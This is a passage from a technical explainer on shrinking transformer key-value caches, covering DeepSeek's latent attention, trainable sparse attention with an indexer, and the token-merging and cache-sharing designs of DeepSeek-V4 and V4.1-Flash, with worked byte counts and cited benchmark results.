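DeepSeek solves this by keeping position out of the latent vector. Each layer computes an additional key of 64 numbers directly from the token's vector, rotates it, and caches it with the latent vector. All heads share this key, and each head compares it with its own additional rotated query. The score is the sum of two dot products, one for content and one for position.

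In *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques*, Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025) suspect that this small key also improves performance. They were surprised that DeepSeek reported better performance from latent attention than from multi-head attention, because short vectors carry less information. They think the new treatment of position probably explains the gain, but DeepSeek published no experiment that isolates its effect.

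### What the cache stores

For each token, latent attention stores a latent vector of 512 numbers and a position key of 64 in every layer, or 576 numbers in total. GQA-8 stores 2 × 8 × 128 = 2,048, and multi-query attention stores 256. At 2 bytes per number, a latent entry takes 1,152 bytes. The reference model would store 9.2 GB for a text of 100,000 tokens, compared with 32.8 GB for GQA-8. This reduction equals 1.8 halvings from GQA-8, or 4.8 from multi-head attention.

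Published cache sizes agree with this count. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek's model with two that use grouped-query attention. The cache sizes of those two match the count for GQA-8 with 80 and 126 layers.

| Model | Attention | Layers × bytes per layer | Kilobytes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 61 × 1,152 | 70.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 80 × 4,096 | 327.7 |
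| Llama-3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 126 × 4,096 | 516.1 |

DeepSeek-V3's cache is 4.7 times smaller than Qwen's and 7.3 times smaller than Llama's, but latent attention accounts for only a 3.6-fold difference in each case. The rest comes from DeepSeek-V3 having fewer layers.

The choice of baseline can change the apparent saving even more. Ganjihal calculates a 57-fold reduction for DeepSeek-V3 by comparing it with a hypothetical multi-head version that has the same 128 heads. On the reference model, which has 64 heads, the reduction is 28-fold. The latent entry is the same size in both cases because its length doesn't depend on the number of heads, so the difference comes entirely from the size of the multi-head baseline.

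### How much of the 93.3 per cent is latent attention?

DeepSeek announced in 2024 that DeepSeek-V2's cache was 93.3 per cent smaller than that of the company's first large model. This figure overstates the saving from latent attention, though later papers often repeat it as that saving. The earlier model stored 389,120 bytes per token, so a 93.3 per cent cut would leave about 26,000. DeepSeek-V2's latent entries are the same size as those of DeepSeek-V3, whose cache takes 70,272 bytes per token at 16 bits per number, only 82 per cent less than the earlier model's.

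Latent attention itself saves less than 82 per cent. The earlier model's 389,120 bytes correspond to 95 layers of GQA-8, and part of the reduction comes from the later model having fewer layers. Per layer, replacing GQA-8 with latent attention saves 72 per cent. The headline figure is equivalent to 3.9 halvings of the cache, compared with 2.5 for 82 per cent and 1.8 for 72 per cent. Measured in halvings, the headline figure is therefore about twice what latent attention actually saves over grouped-query attention.

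Other headline figures also combine several savings. Ji and colleagues report a 92.19 per cent reduction in cache size for Llama-2-7B, but this includes storing each number in 4 bits instead of 16. Latent attention alone reduces the cache by 68.75 per cent.

### Is it better than grouped-query attention at the same size?

Latent attention's smaller cache would be less impressive if grouped-query attention with fewer groups did just as well. *TransMLA* (Meng, Yao and Zhang, 2025) proves that latent attention can reproduce any grouped-query layer with the same cache size, but that grouped-query attention cannot reproduce every latent attention layer at that size.

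The proof starts with a grouped-query layer, which copies each stored key to several heads. Copying the columns of the matrix that produces the keys has the same effect. The added columns are duplicates, so the enlarged matrix splits exactly into a down-projection to the original cache size and an up-projection that makes the copies. Latent attention can use this up-projection or others that give each head a different key, which grouped-query attention can't do. The proof leaves out rotary position encoding, and it covers what a layer can represent, which may differ from what it learns in training.

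Meng and colleagues also tested the idea on Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 query heads and four sets of keys and values. They rewrote its layers in latent form, keeping the cache at 1,024 numbers per layer, then trained both versions on the same instructions. The latent version had a lower training loss and scored higher, especially in mathematics and programming. It had slightly more parameters, 7.7 billion instead of 7.6 billion, but these can't explain the gain on their own, because adding them without splitting the matrices in the same way only raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 81.96 to 82.11 per cent.

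Latent attention does less well when models are trained from scratch. In *Compressed Convolutional Attention*, Figliolia, Alonso and colleagues (2025) trained models with one billion parameters on 300 billion tokens. They gave the latent and grouped-query versions equal numbers of parameters and a cache one quarter the size of the multi-head version's. The grouped-query model matched multi-head attention's loss of 2.297, while the latent model reached a worse 2.321. On five tests of reasoning and common sense, the latent model did slightly better, averaging 57.7 (the paper prints 58.2, which doesn't match its individual scores) compared with 57.2 for the grouped-query model. These differences are small, and the researchers were promoting a rival design, but the results don't show a clear advantage for latent attention at equal size.

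The Chinese company Zhipu compared the designs at the sizes developers use in practice, and found that the result depended on how it trained the model. *GLM-5* (2026) reports that latent attention with 576 numbers per layer at first performed worse than GQA-8 with 2,048, scoring 33.5 against 38.5 on HumanEval, a programming test. Zhipu used a training method called Muon, which evens out the changes it makes to each matrix. The up-projections combine all the heads in one matrix, so the engineers split them to let Muon treat each head separately. This raised the latent model's score to 36.7, and they judged that it now matched GQA-8 overall, with 28 per cent of the cache.

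### The price in arithmetic and code

With folding, a head compares 576 numbers with each cached entry instead of 128, then averages 512 instead of 128. In the reference model, this takes 4.25 times as much arithmetic per decoding step as multi-head or grouped-query attention.

Decoding usually leaves enough arithmetic capacity idle to absorb this. For a text of 100,000 tokens, an H100 would take about 2.8 milliseconds to read the reference model's latent cache and about 1.1 milliseconds to do the arithmetic. A model with more heads leaves less capacity idle. Zadouri and colleagues calculate that latent attention performs about two operations per byte for each query head, or 256 per byte for DeepSeek-V3. The H100's limit is 295, so DeepSeek-V3 uses the chip almost fully.

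A design that suits one chip can therefore be slow on another. Zhipu's engineers thought DeepSeek's number of heads suited the H800, the Nvidia chip DeepSeek used, but not other hardware. For GLM-5 they cut the number of heads by a third and lengthened each head's keys from 192 to 256 numbers. This kept training compute constant and reduced the compute needed for decoding.

Latent attention saves no arithmetic during training and prefill, because the model expands the latent vectors into full keys and values. Figliolia and colleagues calculate that these up-projections make it require slightly more arithmetic than multi-head attention. Their design also shortens the queries and computes attention entirely on the short vectors. It processed a 16,000-token prompt about 1.7 times as fast as multi-head attention.

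Latent attention also has the same copying problem as multi-query attention. If engineers divide a layer's heads between several chips, every chip needs a copy of the whole latent entry. On eight chips, each chip stores 576 numbers per layer and token with latent attention, compared with 256 with GQA-8. For the reference model and a text of 100,000 tokens, reading the cache would take 2.8 milliseconds with latent attention and 1.2 with GQA-8. GQA-8 has the smaller cache per chip when there are four or more chips.

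Dividing the cache by user, as Pope and colleagues did for PaLM, avoids the copies. Zadouri and colleagues instead split the latent vector into two halves, each used by half of the heads, so two chips can each store one half. In a model with 1.47 billion parameters, this version averaged 60.0 per cent on a set of tests, against 59.1 for ordinary latent attention. It produced up to twice as many tokens per second in serving tests.

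Latent attention also makes the software more complicated. Ding and colleagues point out that it needs custom kernels (the low-level programs that run on the chip) and a non-standard system for serving the model. Several developers of large models have still adopted it. *MLAfication* (Wang, Xie and Ji, 2026) lists DeepSeek's models up to V3.2, the Kimi K2 and K3 models, and the GLM-5 series.

### What it costs to convert existing models

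Ji and colleagues developed a way to convert trained multi-head and grouped-query models to latent attention. They first remove the rotation from most of each key, because only unrotated numbers can go into the latent vector. Then they split the existing key and value matrices into a down-projection and up-projections using singular value decomposition, a standard method for approximating a large matrix as the product of two thin ones. Finally, they train the model briefly to recover lost performance.

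Which pairs of numbers keep their rotation matters a great deal. In a model with 135 million parameters, the average score fell by 6.5 points when the slowest-rotating pairs kept their rotation, but by only 0.5 points when the pairs that contributed most to the attention scores kept theirs.

The additional training used 0.3 to 0.6 per cent as many tokens as the original training. Llama-2-7B, which has full multi-head attention, needed 6 billion. The model's average score on six tests of common sense and knowledge fell by 0.7 points with a 69 per cent smaller cache and by 1.3 points with an 87.5 per cent smaller one. On LongBench, a set of tasks with long texts, the larger cut lowered the score from 27.4 to 24.4.

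Ji and colleagues found that larger models lost less and suggested this might be a general law. But their two smallest models had grouped-query attention and their two largest had multi-head attention, so the larger models also had more redundancy to remove.

Models need the additional training most for long texts. Wang and colleagues converted Qwen2.5-7B without it and reduced the cache by 44 per cent. The average on short tests fell only from 63.4 to 60.4, but the LongBench score fell from 29.1 to 7.5. The team suspects that removing most of the rotation weakens the model's ability to track position. *GQLA* (2026) traces most of the loss in its own conversions without additional training to compressing keys and values into one shared vector.

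Many newer models, including Qwen3, posed another obstacle because they rescale every key to a standard size to keep attention scores from growing too large. The scale depends on the full key, which folding is meant to avoid computing. Wang and colleagues replaced the scale with a fixed average for each set of keys. In the example they checked, this average stayed between 0.82 and 0.83 for texts of 1,000 to 16,000 tokens, so the approximation seems reasonable.

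Repairing the converted model also took less compute. It learns to reproduce the original model's predictions, and only the parameters for the queries, keys and values are trained. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, this meant training 0.5 billion of 30.5 billion parameters on at most 2 billion tokens, compared with the 36 trillion tokens used to train the original.

| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Numbers per layer and token | Average on short tests | LongBench | Relative serving speed |
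|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, grouped-query | 1,024 | 66.0 | 32.7 | 1.0 |
| Latent vector of 512 | 576 | 65.4 | 31.4 | 1.45 |
| Latent vector of 256 | 320 | 64.7 | 29.5 | 2.37 |
| Latent vector of 128 | 192 | 62.8 | 28.0 | 3.00 |

The speeds are for 256 simultaneous requests, each with a prompt and an answer of 16,000 tokens. Storing the shortest version's cache in 8 bits per number raised the speed to 5.35 times the original.

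Some of the lost quality comes from the additional training rather than from compression. When Wang and colleagues gave the unconverted model the same training, its LongBench score fell too. The version with a latent vector of 256 scored 3.1 points below the original model but only 0.13 below this control. The control isolates the effect of the design, but a company that converts a model still takes the full loss unless it has better training data.

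Conversion also tends to reduce quality more when a model already shares keys and values. Relative to their controls, an 81 per cent cut lowered the short-test average of the multi-head model SmolLM-1.7B by 1.3 points and that of the grouped-query model Qwen2.5-7B by 3.8. The two models differ in other ways, but Wang and colleagues also conclude that grouped-query attention leaves less to compress. Qwen3-30B-A3B has only four sets of keys and values, so a latent entry of DeepSeek's size saves 0.8 halvings, compared with 1.8 for a model with eight sets.

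## What does trainable sparse attention save?

Trainable sparse attention saves reading and arithmetic, but not cache memory. A model with this kind of attention learns during training which earlier tokens to read at each step. It still stores all of them, because it may need the skipped tokens later. DeepSeek developed the two best-known designs, Native Sparse Attention in February 2025 and DeepSeek Sparse Attention in September 2025. After a text of 128,000 tokens, DeepSeek Sparse Attention runs each layer's attention on only 2,048 of them. But it makes the reference model's latent cache 22 per cent larger, because the part that chooses the tokens needs a small cache of its own.

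### Why reading less doesn't free memory

For a text of T tokens, a full-attention layer with H heads stores HT key-value pairs and reads them all at each step. Fu, Wang and Li (2026) point out in *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* that sparse attention also stores HT pairs but reads only αHT of them, where α is the share of the text that the model selects.

*HiSparse* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that attention came to need much less computation but just as much memory. This matters to companies that serve many users at once. *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured the speed of a 30-billion-parameter model with DeepSeek Sparse Attention. When the text grew from 10,000 to 200,000 tokens, a single user's answer slowed only from 73.5 to 58 tokens per second. But the total output of a chip whose memory was full of caches fell from 2,700 to 197 tokens per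 second, because the chip had room for far fewer users.

A sparse design can save storage by permanently assigning each token to only some heads. Fu and colleagues' model sends each token to 8 of its 32 heads, and only those heads store it. The cache is a quarter the size of an ordinary 32-head cache, and each step reads about a sixteenth as much. However, a head can never look up a token it didn't store, whereas DeepSeek's two designs keep the whole text available to every query.

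### Why earlier methods often ran no faster

Most earlier sparse methods skipped tokens in models trained with full attention. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Native Sparse Attention* that many of these methods reduced theoretical computation but saved little time in practice.

Some sparse attention methods help in only one phase of inference. H2O skips tokens during decoding but needs a compute-heavy prefill, so it does little for someone summarising a book. MInference speeds up only prefill, so it does little for a model that writes a long chain of reasoning.

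Other sparse attention methods worked badly with grouped-query attention. In Quest, for example, each head selects its own parts of the cache. This reduces how much the chip reads under multi-head attention, where each head has its own keys and values. But if 16 heads share one set, the chip must read every part that any of them selects. If each head selects 1,024 tokens with no overlap, the chip reads 16,384.

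Chips also read neighbouring data much faster than scattered data, so methods that pick single tokens from all over the text can lose much of the time they save.

Skipping tokens after training tends to lower quality too. Yuan and colleagues cite a finding that the top 20 per cent of tokens by attention weight receive only 70 per cent of the total, so skipping the rest removes information that a model trained with full attention has learned to use. Training the model with tokens skipped could help it adapt, but some methods choose tokens by clustering or hashing. Training can't improve those choices because these steps provide no signal about which choices would have been better.

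### How Native Sparse Attention works

Yuan and colleagues trained a model with sparse attention from the start. In each layer, three branches attend to the earlier text at different levels of detail.

| Branch | What it reads | Entries read at 65,536 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed | One summary entry for every 16 tokens | 4,096 |
| Selected | 16 blocks of 64 tokens, in full | 1,024 |
| Sliding window | The latest 512 tokens, in full | 512 |
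| Total | | 5,632 |

In the compressed branch, a small network turns the keys of 32 neighbouring tokens into one key, and another does the same for their values. Each group starts 16 tokens after the previous one, so the groups overlap and are less likely to split a connected passage.

The selected branch uses the compressed branch's attention weights on the summary entries to estimate which parts of the text matter for the current query. The model adds up these weights for each block of 64 tokens, then reads the highest-scoring blocks in full. It always includes the first block and the two latest.

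Selecting whole blocks lets the chip read neighbouring data. Yuan and colleagues found that neighbouring tokens often have similar attention weights, so selecting them together should also lose little information. Heads that share keys and values use the same blocks, selected by their summed scores, so the chip loads each block only once for the group.

The sliding window supplies the most recent text. Models learn local patterns quickly, so without a separate branch for them, the other two branches might learn little else. Each branch also has its own keys and values, to keep local patterns from interfering with what the other branches learn.

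The layer then mixes the three results:

output = g₁ × compressed + g₂ × selected + g₃ × window

The gates g₁, g₂ and g₃ are numbers between 0 and 1, which another small network computes from the current token. A model might rely mostly on the window when finishing a common phrase, and give more weight to the selected blocks when repeating a name from the first page.

Besides the full keys and values, the model stores one compressed entry for every 16 tokens, so the cache for a long text is about 6 per cent larger than under full attention. Since the model reads all the compressed entries at every step, it reads at least a sixteenth of what full attention reads, however long the text.

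### What the 27-billion-parameter test found

Yuan and colleagues trained two models with 27 billion parameters, one with Native Sparse Attention and one with full attention. They trained each on about 260 billion tokens (one passage of the paper gives 270 billion). Both had 64 heads in four groups.

| Test | Full attention, per cent | Native Sparse Attention, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine general tests | 44.3 | 45.6 |
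| LongBench, tasks with long texts | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| AIME 2024, answers of up to 8,192 tokens | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024, answers of up to 16,384 tokens | 9.2 | 14.6 |

The general tests are little help in judging the effect of skipping tokens, because most of their questions are short and the sparse model reads nearly all of a short text. LongBench is more informative. Yuan and colleagues also used it to test methods that skip tokens only after training, and let each read 2,560 tokens per query. Quest scored 39.2 per cent. Another method computed all the attention weights first and kept the tokens with the highest weights. That is close to the best possible choice of tokens, but the method still scored only 42.3 per cent. The sparse model's advantage therefore seems to come from training with sparse attention and not just from choosing tokens well.

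The difference on AIME, a mathematics competition, is large, but AIME has only 30 problems and both models solved few of them. Before the test, Yuan and colleagues trained both on 10 billion tokens of mathematical reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, another of the company's models.

The researchers measured the speed of attention on Nvidia's A100 chips with texts of 64,000 tokens. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, ran 9 times as fast as with full attention. The backward pass, which works out how training should change each weight, ran 6 times as fast. Averaged over all positions in a text of that length, the sparse model reads about 9.1 times fewer entries, so the forward pass achieved almost all of the theoretical speedup.

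Yuan and colleagues calculated their 11.6-fold speed-up for decoding rather than measuring it. They divided 65,536 entries by 5,632, which assumes that decoding time is proportional to the amount of cache read. The figure also covers attention alone. They cite estimates that attention takes 70 to 80 per cent of decoding time at this length, in which case the whole model would generate text 2.8 to 3.7 times as fast.

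### How DeepSeek's indexer chooses tokens

DeepSeek used a different design when it added sparse attention to its main model. It released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp in September 2025 and the final version, DeepSeek-V3.2, in December. According to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), sparse attention is the only change to the architecture of the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus. The new model keeps latent attention but adds an indexer to each layer, a small network that scores every earlier token. Attention then reads only the entries for the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens.

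The indexer has its own queries and keys. For the current token t and an earlier token s, it computes:

score(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU(q(t, j) · k(s))

Here q(t, j) is the query of indexer head j, w(t, j) is the weight the model gives that head for this token, and k(s) is the earlier token's indexer key. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two heads with dot products of 3 and −2 and weights of 0.5 and 0.8 would give a score of 0.5 × 3 + 0.8 × 0 = 1.5. DeepSeek chose ReLU because it is fast to compute.

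The released model has 64 indexer heads, and each indexer key has 128 numbers, according to Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V3.2* documentation. All the indexer heads share one key per token, as in multi-query attention.

This design selects single tokens instead of blocks and trains the selector with a separate objective. Yuan and colleagues, several of them at DeepSeek, had argued against both choices earlier that year. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model, a block selector with its own training objective led to a higher loss than Native Sparse Attention. Two differences probably make the approach work better in DeepSeek-V3.2. The indexer can learn from a model that already has good full attention. Latent attention also lets all 128 heads share one entry per token, so every head uses each entry the chip fetches.

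### How DeepSeek trained the sparse model

DeepSeek started from the trained V3.1-Terminus model and continued training it in two stages. In the first, the model still used full attention, and the engineers trained only the indexers. For each query, they added up the attention weights of all the heads to measure how much the layer used each earlier token, then trained the indexer to reproduce this distribution. This stage took 1,000 steps and 2.1 billion tokens.

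In the second stage, the model read only the 2,048 selected entries per query, and the engineers trained all of its parameters. The main model learned to predict the next token, while the indexer continued to learn from the attention weights, but now only from those of the selected tokens. This stage took 15,000 steps and 943.7 billion tokens, over 150 times as many tokens as Ji and colleagues needed to convert Llama-2-7B to latent attention.

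Bai and colleagues also used two stages to build a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model from the base version of Zhipu's GLM-4.7-Flash. It performed about as well as the original GLM-4.7-Flash. The full procedure takes a lot of computing, so for some experiments they used a separate, less demanding conversion, with 1,000 steps of the first stage and 4,000 of the second.

DeepSeek gave V3.2-Exp the same further training as V3.1-Terminus, so that a comparison would mainly show the effect of V3.2-Exp's sparse attention. In the results published by The Decoder, both models scored 85.0 per cent on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions. The sparse model fell from 86.1 to 83.6 on HMMT, a mathematics competition, but rose from 88.4 to 89.3 on AIME 2025. DeepSeek attributed most of the losses to the sparse model's shorter answers, and the losses disappeared when the two models wrote answers of similar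 length. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher.

### What one step reads at 128,000 tokens

Suppose the reference model has latent attention and DeepSeek's indexer, and is about to generate the next token after 128,000 tokens of text. At 2 bytes per number, a latent entry takes 1,152 bytes and an indexer key takes 256.

| Reference model, one decoding step | Without selection | With selection |
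|---|---|---|
| Latent entries read per layer | 128,000 | 2,048 |
| Indexer keys read per layer | 0 | 128,000 |
| Data read, all layers | 11.8 GB | 2.8 GB |
| Multiplications, all layers | 713 billion | 95 billion |
| Cache stored | 11.8 GB | 14.4 GB |

Sparse attention reads 62.5 times fewer latent entries, but the total data read falls only 4.2-fold. To select those entries, the model reads the full cache of indexer keys at every step, as *XM-Sparse* (2026) describes. These keys make up 93 per cent of the data it still reads. An H100 would take 0.8 milliseconds to read the data instead of 3.5.

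Selection reduces cache reading by 2.1 halvings, but it increases storage by 0.3 of a doubling, from 92,160 to 112,640 bytes per token in the reference model. The developers of the serving software vLLM estimate that the cache for DeepSeek-V3.2's 61 layers, including the indexer keys, takes 83.9 GiB (90 GB) at about a million tokens.

Selection reduces the data read nearly eightfold if only the indexer keys are stored in 8 bits, and between four- and fivefold if the latent cache is too. The second figure assumes the 8-bit format that vLLM uses for this model, in which a latent entry takes 656 bytes because the position key stays at 16 bits.

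The saving also depends on the length of the text. At 10,000 tokens, selection would cut the data the reference model reads by a factor of 2.3. For very long texts, the factor approaches a limit of 4.5, the ratio of the size of a latent entry to that of an indexer key. Up to 2,048 tokens, selection saves nothing because the model still reads every entry. Nvidia's engineers therefore skip the indexer for such short texts, which made the model about 3 per cent faster with prompts and answers of 1,000 tokens each.

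### The indexer's share of the work

In the reference model, the indexer takes 8,192 multiplications to score a token, while attention takes 69,632 to read one. But the indexer scores the whole text, so at 128,000 tokens it accounts for 88 per cent of the arithmetic that remains.

The problem is worse in prefill, where every token in the prompt must be scored against all the tokens before it. Doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the scoring work, while the work of attention itself only doubles if each token attends to a fixed number of selected tokens.

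Bai and colleagues measured how much time the indexers take by removing them from some layers of their 30-billion-parameter model and having those layers reuse an earlier layer's selections. Prefill of 200,000 tokens took 19.5 seconds with all the indexers, 13.7 with half of them and 10.7 with a quarter. Both reductions imply that the full set took nearly 12 seconds, or 60 per cent of the total. At 10,000 tokens, the same calculation puts the indexers' share at about a third.

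The researchers could remove three quarters of the indexers with little effect on quality, because neighbouring layers choose 70 to 100 per cent of the same tokens. But keeping every fourth indexer lowered quality unless they had trained the indexers to serve several layers. Without such training, they had to test the layers one by one and remove the indexers whose removal reduced quality least.

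Reusing token selections forces several layers to read the same tokens. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead lets four layers share one compressed cache of indexer keys, from which each layer makes its own selection. This reduced the storage for indexer keys in DeepSeek-V3.2 by 61 per cent but left the main cache unchanged. In a faster version, the first layer scans the whole text and the other three choose only from its best candidates, which made the indexers 2.3 to 2.7 times as fast during decoding.

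The selection step also needs careful programming. Nvidia's engineers write that turning sparse attention into real speed is "still challenging". Their program finds the 2,048 highest scores 7.4 times as fast as the standard one in PyTorch, a widely used library. Switching to it made the whole model 14 to 40 per cent faster, depending on how they ran it.

### Costs and prices

DeepSeek reports a significant speed-up on long texts. It estimated the cost of each token by measuring its own service on H800 chips, at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. These estimates include the engineers' software improvements, so they don't isolate the effect of sparse attention.

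When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, it cut its API prices by more than 50 per cent. Caixin Global (2025) reported reductions of up to 75 per cent. According to heise online's *DeepSeek cuts API prices by 50 per cent and introduces V3.2-Exp*, the price of a million input tokens fell from $0.56 to $0.28, or to $0.028 if the input was already cached. A million output tokens cost $0.42 after the cut.

DeepSeek's price cuts are weak evidence of how much the design saved. They also applied to short texts, where sparse attention saves little or nothing, and heise online described them as an aggressive move in a competitive market. DeepSeek may have passed on savings from elsewhere or accepted a lower margin.

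### Moving the cache to cheaper memory

Sparse attention makes it practical to keep most of the cache outside the chip's expensive memory. A server's ordinary memory is much larger and cheaper, but the link between it and the chip carries only about 64 GB per second. With full latent attention, the reference model would move 11.8 GB over this link for every token, which would take about 180 milliseconds. With sparse attention, it would move only the selected entries, which total 0.19 GB and would take about 3 milliseconds.

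Xie and colleagues reduced this further by keeping recently used entries on the chip, because a model often selects the same tokens several steps in a row. When the chip had space for twice as many entries as the model selects, it already held 87 per cent of the selected ones. Their system produced up to 4.7 times as many tokens per second on long texts, mainly because each chip could serve more users. The model's answers stayed the same because it still read all the entries it had selected and no others.

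The indexer keys stayed on the chip because the indexer needs all of them at every step. In *LeanSparse*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that these keys can then take up more of the chip's memory than the cache entries kept there. They studied DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model that selects from entries already compressed across several tokens. At 512,000 tokens, the indexer keys in one layer took 7.2 times as much space as a store of 4,096 recently used entries. Pan and colleagues moved these keys to the server's memory too, and kept only short codes for them on the chip. The indexer uses the codes to find candidates, then fetches the original keys only for those. At 950,000 tokens, their system could serve 2.95 times as many requests at once as Xie and colleagues' system.

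## How far have the savings gone in 2026?

In September 2026, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which stores 890 bytes of cache per token. DeepSeek-V3.2, its main model of December 2025, stores about 48,000 bytes per token in 8-bit form. DeepSeek-V4, released in April, reduced the cache by merging neighbouring tokens into shared entries. V4.1-Flash also lets many layers use the same cache and stores each number in about 4 bits. Many other developers instead replaced most of a model's attention layers with layers whose memory stops growing as the text gets longer.

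### How DeepSeek-V4 merges tokens

Latent attention shortens each cache entry but still stores one per token in every layer. DeepSeek's V4 model reduces the number of entries. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes two kinds of attention layer, called compressed sparse attention and heavily compressed attention.

A layer with compressed sparse attention merges every 4 tokens into one entry. It computes a vector c of 512 numbers for each token, along with 512 weights, and then takes a weighted average:

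merged entry = Σᵢ wᵢ ⊙ cᵢ

The symbol ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. Each of the 512 places in the entry has its own set of weights, which sum to one, so one place might come almost entirely from the second token while another mixes all of them. Each entry draws on 8 tokens, its own 4 and the 4 before, so neighbouring entries overlap. The layer still stores only one entry for every 4 tokens.

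An indexer then selects which merged entries to read, as in V3.2. V4-Pro, the larger of the two V4 models, reads 1,024 entries per layer, and V4-Flash reads 512. The layer merges the indexer's keys in the same way, so the indexer scores a quarter as many keys.

Heavily compressed attention merges each non-overlapping block of 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. This is practical because a text of 1,048,576 tokens produces only 8,192 entries. Raschka explains that the two kinds of layer alternate through most of the model, which gives it access to the same text at two levels of detail. Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adds that different layers have different attention patterns, so using one mechanism everywhere would waste capacity.

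For older text, V4 keeps only the merged entries and permanently loses some detail, whereas Native Sparse Attention also kept the full keys and values.

Every layer in V4 also stores the latest 128 tokens unmerged. Without these unmerged entries, a token could not attend to the text immediately before it, because it cannot attend to a merged entry that includes later tokens. According to vLLM, the first tokens of a text would have no merged entry to attend to at all in a heavily compressed layer. In V4-Pro, the unmerged entries take up about 8 MB in total at 2 bytes per number, however long the text is.

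Both kinds of layer return to the idea of multi-query attention, storing one entry for all heads. A single vector of 512 numbers serves as both key and value, as in latent attention during decoding. V4 has no up-projections for keys and values, so it uses the shared entry directly during training and prefill too.

Using one vector as both key and value causes a problem with position encoding. Rotary encoding rotates the last 64 numbers of each entry by an angle that depends on the entry's position. This is useful in a key, but in a value it would make the layer's output depend on the entry's absolute position in the text. V4 therefore rotates the output back by an angle that depends on the query's position, so that position affects the output only through the distance between query and entry.

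### What V4 saves

At 2 bytes per number, a merged entry takes 1,024 bytes and an indexer key takes 256. A layer with compressed sparse attention stores both once every 4 tokens, which comes to 320 bytes per token. A heavily compressed layer stores 1,024 bytes once every 128 tokens, or 8 bytes per token. V4-Pro has 30 layers of the first kind and 31 of the second:

30 × 320 + 31 × 8 = 9,848 bytes per token

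At the same precision, V3.2 would store 85,888 bytes per token, 8.7 times as much as V4-Pro. Almost all of V4-Pro's cache is in the layers that merge 4 tokens. The heavily compressed layers make up half of the model but hold less than 3 per cent of the cache.

DeepSeek stores most of each entry in 8 bits, the 64 position numbers in 16 bits and the indexer keys in 4 bits. This brings V4-Pro down to about 5,000 bytes per token. DeepSeek reports the following figures at one million tokens:

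| | V4-Pro | V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion | 284 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 49 billion | 13 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 43 |
| Cache, relative to V3.2 | 10% | 7% |
| Arithmetic per new token, relative to V3.2 | 27% | 10% |

V4-Flash has the smaller cache because it has fewer layers, not because it compresses more. The arithmetic covers the whole model, including the feed-forward networks, so V4-Flash's 10 per cent partly reflects how few parameters it uses per token. DeepSeek also counts a low-precision operation as less computation than a high-precision one.

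Raschka reads these percentages as results for the whole model, because DeepSeek changed the numerical precision, training and software along with the attention. For the cache, though, the published dimensions allow a rough separation of the effects of attention and precision. The percentages match a comparison with V3.2 in 8-bit form. Fewer and slightly shorter entries shrink the cache 8.7-fold, and lower precision adds only about a tenth to that reduction, because V3.2 can also use 8 bits.

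DeepSeek also puts V4's cache at about 2 per cent of the size of a GQA-8 cache stored at 16 bits per number. Lower precision matters more in this comparison. V4-Pro's design makes the cache about 25 times smaller than that of GQA-8 with the same number of layers, and its storage format then halves it.

V4 also reads less of its cache. At one million tokens, the published dimensions imply that V4-Pro reads about 0.7 GB per decoding step, roughly a twelfth of what V3.2 reads in 8-bit form. Indexer keys make up three quarters of this, so selecting entries still takes more reading than using them.

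If the reference model used each kind of attention in 40 of its 80 layers, it would store 13,120 bytes per token at 2 bytes per number. That is 7.6 halvings below multi-head attention and 3.1 below latent attention with DeepSeek's indexer.

### How V4.1-Flash shares caches between layers

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) divides the model's 40 layers into an encoder and a decoder of 20 layers each. The decoder's long-range cache comes from the output of the last encoder layer, whereas every layer in an ordinary transformer computes its keys and values from its own input. DeepSeek based this on YOCO, a 2024 design in which the upper half of a model uses the cache that the lower half produces.

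The main benefit of this division is that prefill takes less compute. Nearly all of the prompt passes through only the 20 encoder layers, since their output is enough to fill the decoder's long-range cache. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token when processing the prompt and 16 billion when generating text. The last 128 prompt tokens also pass through the decoder, because its layers still compute their own windows of recent tokens.

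The memory saving comes from letting layers share one version of the decoder's entries. Computing those entries from the encoder does not save memory by itself, because each of the 20 decoder layers could still store its own version. DeepSeek gives 38 of the 40 layers one of three modes, and the other two layers have only a window.

| Mode | Long-range cache | Selection of entries | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
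| Full | Stores its own | Makes its own | 4 |
| Reindex | Uses an earlier layer's | Makes its own | 4 |
| Reuse | Uses an earlier layer's | Uses an earlier layer's | 30 |

The encoder's 18 layers share three caches, one for each group of six, and the decoder's 20 layers all share one. The layers still compute different things because each has its own queries and its own window of recent tokens.

Bai and colleagues' method shares only the selections, so the main cache stays as large as before. V4.1-Flash saves memory because its layers share the cache entries.

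Sharing saves so much memory that DeepSeek could merge fewer tokens than in V4. The encoder caches merge 2 tokens into one entry, and the decoder cache merges none. Without sharing, the 38 layers would store 18 × ½ + 20 = 29 entries per token. With sharing they store 2.5, compared with 5.4 for V4-Flash. V4.1-Flash therefore has a smaller cache than V4-Flash even though it keeps a more detailed record of the text.

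DeepSeek also reduced the work of searching that record. The first decoder layer scores the whole text and picks up to 2,048 blocks of 8 entries. The four Reindex layers then search only these candidates, at most 16,384 entries. When the text grows 256-fold, from about 4,000 tokens to a million, the arithmetic for each new token rises by only a quarter, with low-precision operations again given less weight.

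### Where the 890 bytes come from

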